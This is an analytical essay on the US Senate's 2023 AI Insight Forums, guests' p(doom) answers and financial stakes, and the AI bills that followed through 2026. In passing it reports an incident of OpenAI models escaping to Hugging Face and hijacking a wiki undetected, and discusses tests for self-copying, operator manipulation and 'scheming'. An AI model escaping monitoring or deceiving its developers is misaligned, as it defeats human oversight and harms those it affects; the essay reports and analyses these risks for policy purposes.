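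A narrower version does predict that leading developers will sound worried, because they can afford to comply with strict rules, and that people who invest in startups will sound calm. Kaplan, Mądry, Casado and Ng all fit this pattern. But they would also fit it if all four were sincere, since worried people founded Anthropic and optimists tend to become investors.

It is unclear what the guests at the eighth forum meant by dismissing the regulatory capture theory, because Miller's description combines the idea that regulation could stifle innovation with the idea that companies such as OpenAI want rules to keep others out. Accusing OpenAI of this would have been awkward with Mądry present. Casado and Ng had put their version of the theory in writing, so the rejection was probably not unanimous.

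A rule can favour large companies even if everyone who asked for it was honestly afraid. If a safety licence cost $5 million, a company with annual revenue of $1 billion would spend 0.5 per cent of that revenue on it, while a startup with $10 million would spend half. Congress could avoid much of this disparity by exempting smaller models, for example with a computing-power threshold like the one Bengio supported. A senator worried about regulatory capture would therefore learn more from a bill's details than from arguments about its supporters' motives.

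Kaplan and Casado have both kept to their positions since. In 2024, according to Fortune (2024), Casado was a particularly forceful opponent of SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety testing for large models and that the governor vetoed. Kaplan still sounded worried two years after the forum, when he owned part of Anthropic, then worth $180 billion. *'Ultimate risk'* (Booth, 2025) reports his warning that humanity will have to decide by 2030 whether to let AI systems train themselves to become more powerful. Neither man seems to have adopted a view just for the senators. But both also kept their financial interests, so their consistency doesn't show whether those interests shaped their opinions or the reverse.

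### A test with fifteen written statements

The fifteen published statements let us compare what guests wrote with where they worked. Robert Playter, who runs Boston Dynamics, wrote mainly about robots in *Written Statement of Robert Playter* (2023). He called a robot "doomsday" implausible and wrote that his company knew of no AGI on the immediate horizon. He noted that its Atlas robot could do a backflip but might not tie shoelaces for decades. He was more worried about competition from China and about people attaching weapons to civilian robots, which he wanted Congress to prohibit.

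| Guest | Stake | Stance in the written statement |
|---|---|---|
| Casado | Invests in technology companies | Dismissive: alarm about AI is itself a danger |
| Ng | Invests in AI companies | Dismissive: no plausible path to extinction |
| Playter | Runs a robot maker | Dismissive of robot doomsday |
| Kaplan | Co-founded Anthropic | Worried: prepare for catastrophic risks |
| Mądry | Works for OpenAI | Worried: take catastrophic risk "extremely seriously" |
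| Casagrande | Firm tests models for AI developers | Worried: later models could help people misuse biology |
| Balasubramaniyan | Sells software for detecting fake voices | Not classified |
| Bengio | University professor | Worried: catastrophe is a distinct possibility |
| Russell | University professor | Worried: unacceptable risk, up to extinction |
| Titus | University scientist | In between: gather evidence first |
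| Cummings | University data scientist | In between: audit the harm AI already does |
| Bourgon | Runs a non-profit that studies AI risk | Worried: extinction likely without alignment |
| Bell | Runs a campaign group | Worried: AGI and present harms could both lead to disaster |
| Omaar | Works for a technology think tank | In between: sceptical, but study the risk |
| Haven | Runs a non-profit research institute | In between: deal with present harms first |

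Of the six business guests other than Vijay Balasubramaniyan, three dismissed the risk and three were worried. None of the eight guests from outside business dismissed it. The statements therefore support the weaker reading of Russell's claim, that the people who dismissed the risk had money at stake, but count against the idea that people with money at stake generally dismissed it.

The pattern could also be luck. If stance had nothing to do with employer, the chance that all three dismissive statements came from the six business guests would be

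6/14 × 5/13 × 4/12 = 0.055

or about 1 in 18. That is suggestive, but it depends heavily on Playter, who wrote about robots and did not rule out danger from AGI later on. If he belongs among the guests in between, the chance of the two remaining dismissive statements both coming from business is about 1 in 6.

The hosts' choice of guests may also have created part of the pattern. Arvind Narayanan of Princeton, whom Ng cited in support of his low estimate, had attended the fourth forum rather than the eighth. If the hosts had invited him to the eighth, it might have included a sceptic from a university, who would have been an obvious exception to Russell's division.

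Fifteen people are also too few to separate the effects of financial interest, expertise and earlier beliefs. Dividing them by all three, with only two options for each, produces eight groups averaging fewer than two people. A researcher would need a much larger sample, ideally including people whose views were on record before they took a job or made an investment.

The statements do not record what anyone told Schumer. Bourgon's is dated 29 November, a week before the forum. Kaplan and Mądry wrote much of theirs as "we", on behalf of their companies, whereas Schumer asked each guest for a personal estimate. Titus drew this distinction himself, writing that his views were not necessarily those of the institutions he worked with. A guest who submitted five pages about robots or biology could still have a high or low p(doom) for AGI.

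### The argument over secrecy

Senator Elizabeth Warren, who attended the first forum, called closed-door sessions for technology giants a "terrible precedent" for making laws and asked why the hosts had kept out even the press. Some journalists asked how anyone could ensure accountability, and others described the meeting as "scripted political theater".

The objection to the closed doors matters most when a guest might profit from a law. If a senator later proposes a licence that helps one company, voters have an interest in knowing what that company asked for. The published statements show part of this, but they were written beforehand, so they can't show how guests responded when others challenged them.

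Senator Young defended the format in his 2024 interview with Casado. He said senators often can't go deeply into a subject at ordinary hearings, and that the forums, without cameras, produced "a lot of candid conversation". Some attendees were pleasantly surprised. Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Republican from Wyoming, told reporters she had expected the first forum to be "a nothingburger" but had learned a lot. Surman had expected a bitter argument about open-source AI at the sixth forum and did not get one.

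Without an audience, people may have less reason to argue for show. They may also avoid criticising someone across the table, which could be why participants dismissed the regulatory capture theory so quickly. Agreement in such a meeting is therefore weak evidence that people said what they thought.

Young was not a neutral judge of the format. He told Casado the forums had helped "keep certain colleagues honest" when they might otherwise have moved aggressively to regulate. He also said the hosts had spent at least half the time on the benefits of AI and perhaps should have spent more. His comments are close to what critics of the guest list had feared, although he may have sincerely believed in light regulation without lobbyists persuading him.

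Privacy could have made the p(doom) answers more honest. An OpenAI employee might admit to 20 per cent in a closed room but not on television. But guests had little privacy, since senators, staff, competitors and critics were in the room, and some of them talked to Axios the same day. A careful guest would have expected their answer to get out and spoken accordingly. The three guests whose responses are public, Bourgon, Russell and Omaar, took positions that matched their written statements. Someone else may have said something more revealing that has not become public.

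The harm from secrecy is clearer. Without a transcript, the public can't check Russell's claim by comparing the seventeen guests' answers with their employers, which would take a few minutes. His accusation therefore falls on every business guest, including any who gave a high figure, and those who said zero have never had to explain themselves in public. The hosts could have published the answers without names, grouped only into business and everyone else, since a finer grouping would have identified Amanda Ballantyne, the only guest from a union body.

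The looser format also affected who spoke. Several people told Miller that at the fourth forum, the head of the facial recognition company Clearview AI got a notable amount of time, partly because guests could speak more freely than at a hearing. Dominique Harrison, a racial equity consultant, wanted to reply to claims about the benefits of AI in banking but said there wasn't time to raise her hand again. By contrast, Schumer gave everyone the same thirty seconds to answer his p(doom) question.

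Holding the forums in public would not have guaranteed a better guest list. The Senate record of a public 2025 hearing lists four witnesses, all company executives: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD, Michael Intrator of the cloud company CoreWeave and Brad Smith of Microsoft. Anyone can read what they said, but no witness from outside the industry was there to dispute it. The eighth forum included a much broader range of views, but its public record is much poorer.

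### Sanders's briefing without the companies

In 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders, like Schumer, scheduled a closed session on AI, but with no speakers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta. The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* reported beforehand that the one-hour briefing on 16 September was for senators of both parties, and that the three speakers would be Geoffrey Hinton, Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra.

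One purpose was to discuss a recent incident in which OpenAI's models had broken out to reach the AI platform Hugging Face and then hijacked a German wiki for two months. Independent researchers were a sensible choice. Cotra had investigated the Hugging Face breach, and two outside researchers had discovered the wiki incident, which no monitoring system had caught. Company staff could have added details from their own records, but they would have had a reason to play down the failure.

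The Next Web described the speakers as having no direct stake in the rules Congress writes. Ng would probably disagree, since Tegmark's institute campaigns about the dangers of AI and could attract more donations if senators took up its cause. Sanders had removed the kind of interest Russell complained about but not the kind that worried Ng. He also had a policy in mind, since he had already asked three AI chief executives to stop building.

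If Sanders had asked the three speakers for their p(doom), probably none would have answered zero, since all three had publicly warned about the dangers of AI. That result would have reflected who was invited at least as much as expert opinion.

The Next Web suggested that privacy would spare the speakers the pressure of cameras, which it thought had shaped the 2023 forums. According to Young, the forums had no cameras either, so Warren's objection applies to both the forums and Sanders's event. Sanders could have answered the complaint about balance more easily by adding a fourth speaker, such as Narayanan. Each person would still have had fifteen minutes, about twice what guests had at the eighth forum.

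## What the forums left in the Senate roadmap and later bills

The four hosts published their conclusions on 15 May 2024 in a 31-page roadmap, *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence*. It gives no p(doom) estimate, either from an individual guest or as an average. Its most prominent number is $32 billion a year in funding for AI. Other senators later proposed bills to address catastrophic risks from AI, but Congress had passed none of them by September 2026. Congress did create a Pentagon committee to study advanced AI, including AGI, much like one that Senator Rounds had proposed.

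### What the hosts asked for

The hosts wanted federal spending on non-defence AI innovation to reach "at least $32 billion per year" as soon as possible. They took the figure from the National Security Commission on AI, an earlier federal body, which had recommended $8 billion for the 2024 budget year, $16 billion for 2025 and $32 billion from 2026. The hosts said every guest at the second forum supported spending at least that much. The money would pay for scientific research, chip design, better government computer systems and the testing of AI, but the hosts did not say how much each should get.

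Schumer closed the eighth forum by calling for enforceable guardrails, but the roadmap asked for much less on risk. It only encouraged companies to test their systems and to hold back any that could not meet industry standards. It left committees to work out when the law should require testing before release.

The hosts leaned towards rules based on what an AI system can do, which is closest to what Kaplan and Mądry had described. Other guests had disagreed, with Ng wanting to regulate the uses of AI and Bengio defending computing power as a rough sign of which models to watch. Where nobody can yet measure an ability directly, the hosts suggested that committees look for a substitute measure, which could still be computing power. On open models, they only asked committees to study the differences between open and closed release.

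The roadmap discussed AGI under national security rather than in the chapter on risk. It noted that people disagreed about what AGI is and asked committees to define it with the help of experts, then to "characterize both the likelihood of AGI development and the magnitude of the risks". A p(doom) estimate depends partly on both. Bengio's 20 per cent, for instance, began with a guess about how likely human-level AI was. The roadmap therefore gave committees a more careful version of the question that Schumer had put to seventeen experts five months earlier, without including the experts' answers.

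The hosts renamed the eighth forum "Safeguarding Against AI Risks" but kept the word "doomsday" in the text. They listed "potential doomsday scenarios" among the reasons for forming their group, and used the word again in their summary of the forum. According to that summary, some guests were "very optimistic" and others "quite concerned" about severe harm. This fairly describes the guests' answers to the p(doom) question, which reportedly ranged from zero to double digits, but a senator who missed the meeting could not tell from it how concerned they were.

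### Criticism of the roadmap and the hosts' defence

People worried about catastrophe thought the hosts had avoided the subject. Roll Call's *Downplaying AI's existential risks is a fatal error, some say* (2024) reported that the hosts had "largely sidestepped" the threat to humanity and mentioned existential risks just once. Senator Mitt Romney, a Utah Republican, told the newspaper that the United States had done nothing to restrict the kinds of action that could lead to such harm. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, had argued in a recent report that rules would almost certainly come too late if policymakers waited for concrete harm.

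*The Schumer Report on AI (RTFB)*, a blogger's detailed commentary, makes a similar complaint about the forums themselves. It counts three full forums on everyday harms and three on benefits, but at most part of the last two on existential risk. That slightly understates the attention existential risk got, since Musk and Schmidt had raised it at the first forum. The commentary also objects that the hosts adopted the commission's $32 billion figure and attached a wish list without drawing up a budget. But it approves of much of the list, especially the money for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which does much of the government's work on AI safety.

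Campaigners focused on AI's present harms were also dissatisfied. Accountable Tech said the roadmap was most concrete about industry's priorities, and the $32 billion supports that view, since it is the only request in the roadmap with a dollar figure. But the hosts also backed a "strong comprehensive federal data privacy law" and asked committees to consider banning AI for social scoring, in which a government rates its citizens' behaviour.

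The hosts defended their approach by saying that committees should write the bills. They described the forums as a complement to committees' usual work, needed because AI does not fit within any single committee. In the announcement that DRG News (2024) carried, they presented the roadmap as a set of topics that "merit bipartisan committee consideration". This division of labour is reasonable, because committee members know their fields and a bill is unlikely to get far without their support.

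Although the hosts left much to the committees, they cited six pending bills with approval, on matters such as small-business loans and workforce statistics. None of the six appears in the roadmap's chapter on risk. The hosts did not mention a plan for overseeing the most powerful models, which Romney and three colleagues had sent them four weeks before the roadmap.

### Four tests of influence

A bill that followed the forums did not necessarily come from them. Senators were also holding hearings, reading the news and meeting lobbyists. Four tests can help to separate the forums' influence from everything else:

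- One of the four hosts sponsored the bill.
- A provision matches something that a forum guest proposed.
- The bill or its sponsors mention the forums.
- No version of the bill existed before the forums.

Each test can mislead. Senator Cory Booker's office describes Heinrich as the founder of the Senate's AI caucus and Rounds as its co-chair, so both would probably have sponsored AI bills anyway. Guests often repeated ideas already in circulation, so a senator may have found the same idea elsewhere. A mention may be a courtesy. The tests also miss senators who voted differently because of something they learned at a forum. Still, a bill that passed all four tests would be fairly strong evidence that the forums influenced it.

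### From Casagrande's statement to Romney's bill

The plan Romney sent to the hosts has the best-documented link to the eighth forum. He wrote it with Democrat Jack Reed, Republican Jerry Moran and independent Angus King. None of the four had hosted the forums, so the plan fails the first test.

In their letter of 16 April 2024 (U.S. Senate, 2024), the four senators thanked the forums' hosts for educating their colleagues. They wrote that the forums, along with research and wider debate, had highlighted both the promise of AI and its risks. One of the letter's 28 footnotes cites Rocco Casagrande's written statement for the eighth forum as evidence that some models could help people develop biological weapons or carry out an attack. Most of the others cite government reports, hearings and published research.

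The senators wanted developers to guard against the dangers of biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear weapons. The rules would cover future models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, if they were general-purpose or meant for work in one of the dangerous fields. A developer would need a licence before releasing such a model. The licences would come in tiers, so a developer could release a low-risk model openly but might have to restrict a riskier one to vetted customers. These tiers were a possible compromise in the dispute over open models.

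In December they turned the plan into a bill, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, with Maggie Hassan, a Democrat, as a fifth sponsor. Hassan's office, in *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, confirmed that the group had based it on the April framework. It would have worked like this:

1. A new AI Safety Review Office in the Department of Commerce designs a test for dangerous abilities.
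2. A developer that wants to release a covered model runs the test and sends the office the results.
3. The office may start a review, which it has to finish within 90 days.
4. If the office finds that the developer has not done enough to reduce the danger, it may prohibit the release.
5. The developer can ask for another review or appeal to the Secretary of Commerce.

This was lighter than the April plan. A developer needs government approval under a licensing system, but under the December bill officials could block a model only by choosing to review it and then rejecting it.

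One provision closely matches what guests had asked for. The office would have to establish a "baseline risk", meaning how capable a person is of creating a threat without the model. The test would then measure how much the model added to that. Casagrande and Alexander Titus had told the forum that this comparison was missing. But the senators had also cited RAND's research on the same question, so they could have got the idea without the forum.

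In *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, Reed's office called the April plan the first in Congress to deal exclusively with extreme risks from advanced AI, but some of its parts were older. President Biden had used the same computing threshold in his October 2023 order, and Blumenthal and Hawley had proposed licences for advanced models that September.

The senators left out the danger that had most worried Bourgon, Bengio and Russell. When the senators asked for comments on the April plan, Bourgon's institute cited his forum statement and asked for tests of "model autonomy", including whether a system could copy itself to other computers or manipulate its operators (MIRI, 2024). MIRI wanted these tests to begin during development, because a model might do harm before its release. The senators instead limited the office's required test to chemical, biological,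 radiological, nuclear and cyber risks, so a model that had deceived its operators could still have passed.

One argument for the narrower test is that officials can specify what it means for a model to help with a known weapon. MIRI acknowledged that testing for autonomy was much harder, because testers would have to discover everything a model can do. A limited power may also have been easier to defend against critics who feared that regulators would pursue hypothetical dangers. But a law that covers only misuse does little about loss of control. The main part of the bill that could address it was a study of "unforeseen challenges and new risks", due within three years and at least every two years after that.

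MIRI also warned that the computing threshold would go out of date. It estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability halves about every eight months. On that estimate, a model that took 10²⁶ calculations to train in December 2024 would have an equally capable successor two years later that took

10²⁶ × (1/2)^(24/8) = 1.25 × 10²⁵

calculations. That is an eighth as many, so the later model would escape the rules. The senators had partly foreseen this. The Secretary of Commerce would have to recommend any changes to Congress at least every two years, but Congress would still have had to act on them.

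The letter mentions the forums, but the bill's findings, the opening passage in which sponsors explain why a law is needed, do not. Several findings repeat the letter almost word for word. The findings cite a September 2023 Senate hearing on threats to national security, but they don't mention Casagrande. The drafters may have preferred a public hearing with an official record. If so, the hosts' decision to meet in private made the forums less useful to the people writing laws.

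The five senators introduced the bill on 19 December 2024, fifteen days before that Congress ended and its unfinished bills expired. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group ARI, called it "a bipartisan launchpad for action next Congress". But Romney, the bill's lead sponsor, had not run for re-election and left the Senate in January.

### The Pentagon committee on AGI

On 31 July 2025, Rounds introduced *S. 2604* (2025), which would have ordered the Pentagon to set up an Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Steering Committee of senior officers and officials. The committee would have studied how close AI was to AGI, what rival countries were doing, and how the armed forces could use AGI or defend themselves against it.

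Congress included a very similar committee in the defence authorisation act for 2026, the annual law that sets military policy. DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025) reported in December that the committee was in the compromise text agreed by House and Senate negotiators. The act became law on 18 December 2025. The final version, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025), gives the committee the same two co-chairs as Rounds's bill, almost the same members, and the same deadline of 31 January 2027 for a report. The Pentagon must publish the unclassified part of that report.

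Congress changed the name to the Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee and dropped Rounds's definition of AGI, which covered systems with the potential to match or exceed human intelligence "across most cognitive tasks". The forum hosts had asked committees in 2024 to define AGI better. The law orders officials to study AGI but does not define it, so their report could run into the same confusion as the p(doom) answers.

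In another respect, the law came closer than the bill to the concerns of the eighth forum. Rounds had asked for "ethical and policy guardrails". Congress also wanted technical ones, and told the committee to consider how people could override AI systems. It asked for a policy on reducing the risks of systems more advanced than any that exist. The policy would apply to the Pentagon's own use of AI and would not restrict what companies build.

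The Pentagon's committee somewhat resembles the institute Hodan Omaar proposed, which would have defined AGI and watched for its arrival. But her institute would have involved AI companies, whereas most of the committee's members are military leaders and defence officials. Their interest in what adversaries might do with AGI is closer to Schumer's remarks at the ninth forum, which was on national security.

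Other parts of the same act overlap with the roadmap. The Congressional Research Service, in *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*, describes a Pentagon-wide system for assessing AI models and a task force on "sandboxes", closed computing environments in which staff can experiment safely. According to Lawfare, another section requires the National Security Agency to write guidance on protecting advanced AI from theft or sabotage by foreign states. Bourgon had written that companies could not prevent such theft. These ideas were all familiar by 2025, so the overlap is weak evidence that the forums inspired these provisions.

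### Hawley and Blumenthal's search for likelihoods

The bill closest to Schumer's question was the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced on 29 September 2025. Neither senator had hosted the forums. The bill would require the Department of Energy to test each of the most advanced models and collect data on its "likelihood of adverse AI incidents". Developers would have to take part before releasing a model, and would pay at least $1 million for each day they broke the rules.

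Unlike Romney's group, Hawley and Blumenthal included loss of control. They also covered "scheming", in which a system deceives its developers about its abilities or aims. The department would help Congress judge whether AI could escape human control or threaten humanity's existence. It would also prepare options for preventing or managing superintelligence, possibly including nationalisation. A post on MIRI's website, *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), called the bill "an exciting step" with only a handful of small problems.

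One problem with the bill is its definition of a "loss-of-control scenario", which includes any case in which a system behaves contrary to its instructions. A chatbot that replies in French after its operator has told it to use English would qualify. Suppose a model disobeys an instruction in one conversation out of 1,000, and that each conversation is independent of the others. The chance of at least one such scenario in 10,000 conversations is

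1 − 0.999¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.99995

or almost 100 per cent. That would sound alarming in a report to Congress but reveal very little about whether people could stop a dangerous system. Hawley and Blumenthal wanted measurements instead of hunches, but they would still need to separate trivial failures from serious ones, just as Schumer needed to say what counted as doom.

The bill probably did not come from the forums. It contains no reference to them, and its sponsors were already working on the subject. Blumenthal had chaired the public hearing in July 2023 at which Bengio and Russell testified, and he and Hawley had published their licensing plan before the first forum. LegisLetter's *S. 2938* records no action on the bill after the Senate sent it to the Commerce Committee on the day its sponsors introduced it.

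### Bills the hosts already supported

All four hosts sponsored the *AI Advancement Act of 2023*, which Rounds introduced on 17 October 2023, a week before the second forum. Only the first of the nine forums could therefore have shaped it. It would have made financial regulators report on what they did not know about AI. The Pentagon would have paid outsiders to find faults in its AI models, studied weaknesses in military AI and looked for better ways to share data. The bill died on 3 January 2025, according to BillTrack50.

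The CREATE AI Act is an even clearer example of the hosts using the roadmap to promote an idea they already had. The bill would have given researchers and students access to computing power and data through a shared national resource. This would have helped with a problem Martin Casado raised when he wrote to the eighth forum that universities could not afford to build large models. But Ripon Advance dates the bill to 27 July 2023, almost seven weeks before the first forum, with Heinrich as sponsor and Young and Rounds as co-sponsors. In the roadmap, the hosts urged the Senate to pass it.

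They also recommended the "grand challenges" section of the Future of AI Innovation Act, which Young co-sponsored in spring 2024. Grand challenges are competitions that reward teams for solving ambitious scientific problems. The section fits the enthusiasm for research at the second forum, but the hosts compared it to competitions that government agencies and the private XPRIZE already ran. Neither this bill nor the CREATE AI Act became law before that Congress ended.

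### The federal drafts of 2026

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill called the Great American AI Act. According to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), the 269-page draft would require twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind and suspend state laws on AI development for three years. House Democrats rejected it within hours.

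Max Tegmark had asked for audits, among other things, at the second forum. But a safety group thought the draft did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Another House bill, the FRONTIER Act, followed in July. Restrepo (2026) wrote in *The FRONTIER Act Explained* that it could become the country's first comprehensive system for overseeing the most advanced models.

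By September, senators were negotiating a draft of their own. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that it would give AI companies a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. It would also let the government block the release of unsafe models and would override state AI laws. Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, considered the draft the most likely route to a law that year but expected it to be difficult to pass because the negotiators disagreed about how far to go.

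The power to block a model is close to what Bengio, Bourgon and Russell asked for in 2023. But by 2026 senators had many other reasons to want it, including much more capable models and the two earlier Senate bills on advanced AI. The resemblance shows that the idea had gained support, but not that the eighth forum was responsible.

Some legislators wanted to go further. Representative Greg Casar supported an Artificial Superintelligence Ban Act, which would forbid anyone to develop or deploy AI that surpasses human intelligence or could overthrow a government. Bourgon had also wanted countries to agree not to build smarter-than-human AI until scientists agreed that it was safe.

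### The tests applied

The table uses "unclear" where public evidence does not settle the matter.

| Bill or law | Host as sponsor | Matches a guest's proposal | Mentions the forums | New since the forums | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CREATE AI Act, July 2023 | Heinrich, Rounds and Young | In part: computing for universities | No | No | Expired January 2025 |
| AI Advancement Act, October 2023 | All four | Unclear | No | Unclear | Expired January 2025 |
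| Future of AI Innovation Act, spring 2024 | Young | In part: research funding | Unclear | Unclear | Expired January 2025 |
| Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, December 2024 | None | Yes: a baseline for testing | In the April letter, not in the findings | Yes, though parts are older | Expired January 2025 |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act, September 2025 | None | Yes: government tests before release | No | In part: licensing plan of September 2023 | In committee, June 2026 |
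| Pentagon committee on advanced AI, December 2025 | Rounds, for the similar bill | In part: a body to study AGI | No | Yes, as far as is known | Law |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | None: a House draft | In part: regular audits | Unclear | Unclear | Draft |
| Senate draft, September 2026 | Unclear | Yes: power to block a model | Unclear | Unclear | Under negotiation |

Nothing in the table clearly passes all four tests. Romney's bill has the strongest link to what a guest wrote, but it expired without becoming law. The provision for the Pentagon committee became law and has a link to a host, but its text does not mention the forums.

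### Why so little became law

Romney told Roll Call in June 2024 that his proposal was unlikely to pass that year "because we move as slow as molasses", particularly before an election. This is plausible, but the forums' hosts had also contributed to the delay. Schumer had promised to compress years of work into months, but almost eleven months passed between his speech announcing the forums and the publication of the roadmap. That left less than eight months of the two-year Congress, including the election campaign, for committees to write bills and for both chambers to pass them. The forums had used up much of the time in which Schumer controlled the Senate's agenda.

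Republicans won the Senate majority in the 2024 election, so from January 2025 Schumer, the forums' most powerful sponsor, no longer decided which bills came to a vote. But two of the other hosts, Rounds and Young, were now in the majority, and Congress adopted a version of Rounds's committee that year. The change of majority does not explain why Hawley's bill stalled, since he is a Republican, or why the main bill on extreme risks did not appear until December 2024, since Democrats ran the Senate throughout that year.

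Opposition to regulation mattered too. IBM's Chris Padilla told reporters in June 2024 that the government should make developers and users of AI legally liable for harm instead of licensing models. He also said a colleague had told one of Schumer's briefings that AI was not an existential risk. IBM and its subsidiaries had spent $5.6 million lobbying Congress on AI and other subjects the year before. That doesn't show that IBM changed any senator's mind, and Young seems to have favoured light regulation already.

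By 2026 the opposition was more complicated. A company that dislikes regulation may welcome a federal law that replaces stricter state ones, while a campaigner who wants strict rules may oppose the same law because it would suspend protections states have already passed. The roadmap was little help to negotiators because the hosts had not settled whether federal AI law should override state law.

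The breadth of the agenda is another possible reason. The hosts covered topics ranging from local news and self-driving cars to space debris and fentanyl smuggling. A long list made it easier for four senators from two parties to agree, since each could include what mattered to them, but it gave committees little idea of what to do first. The hosts might have achieved more on advanced AI if they had put one safety bill at the top of the roadmap, though they would first have had to agree on one.

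The election and the change of majority cannot explain why only one of the two 2025 measures succeeded. Rounds's committee and Hawley and Blumenthal's testing programme came before the same Senate within two months of each other, and both dealt with AI that could match or surpass people. Rounds asked military leaders and officials to hold meetings and write a report, and Congress could attach his idea to the annual defence act. Hawley and Blumenthal wanted to stop companies from releasing untested models and fine those that disobeyed, and their separate bill needed its own place on the agenda. Either difference could have been decisive, but two cases are too few to tell which mattered more.
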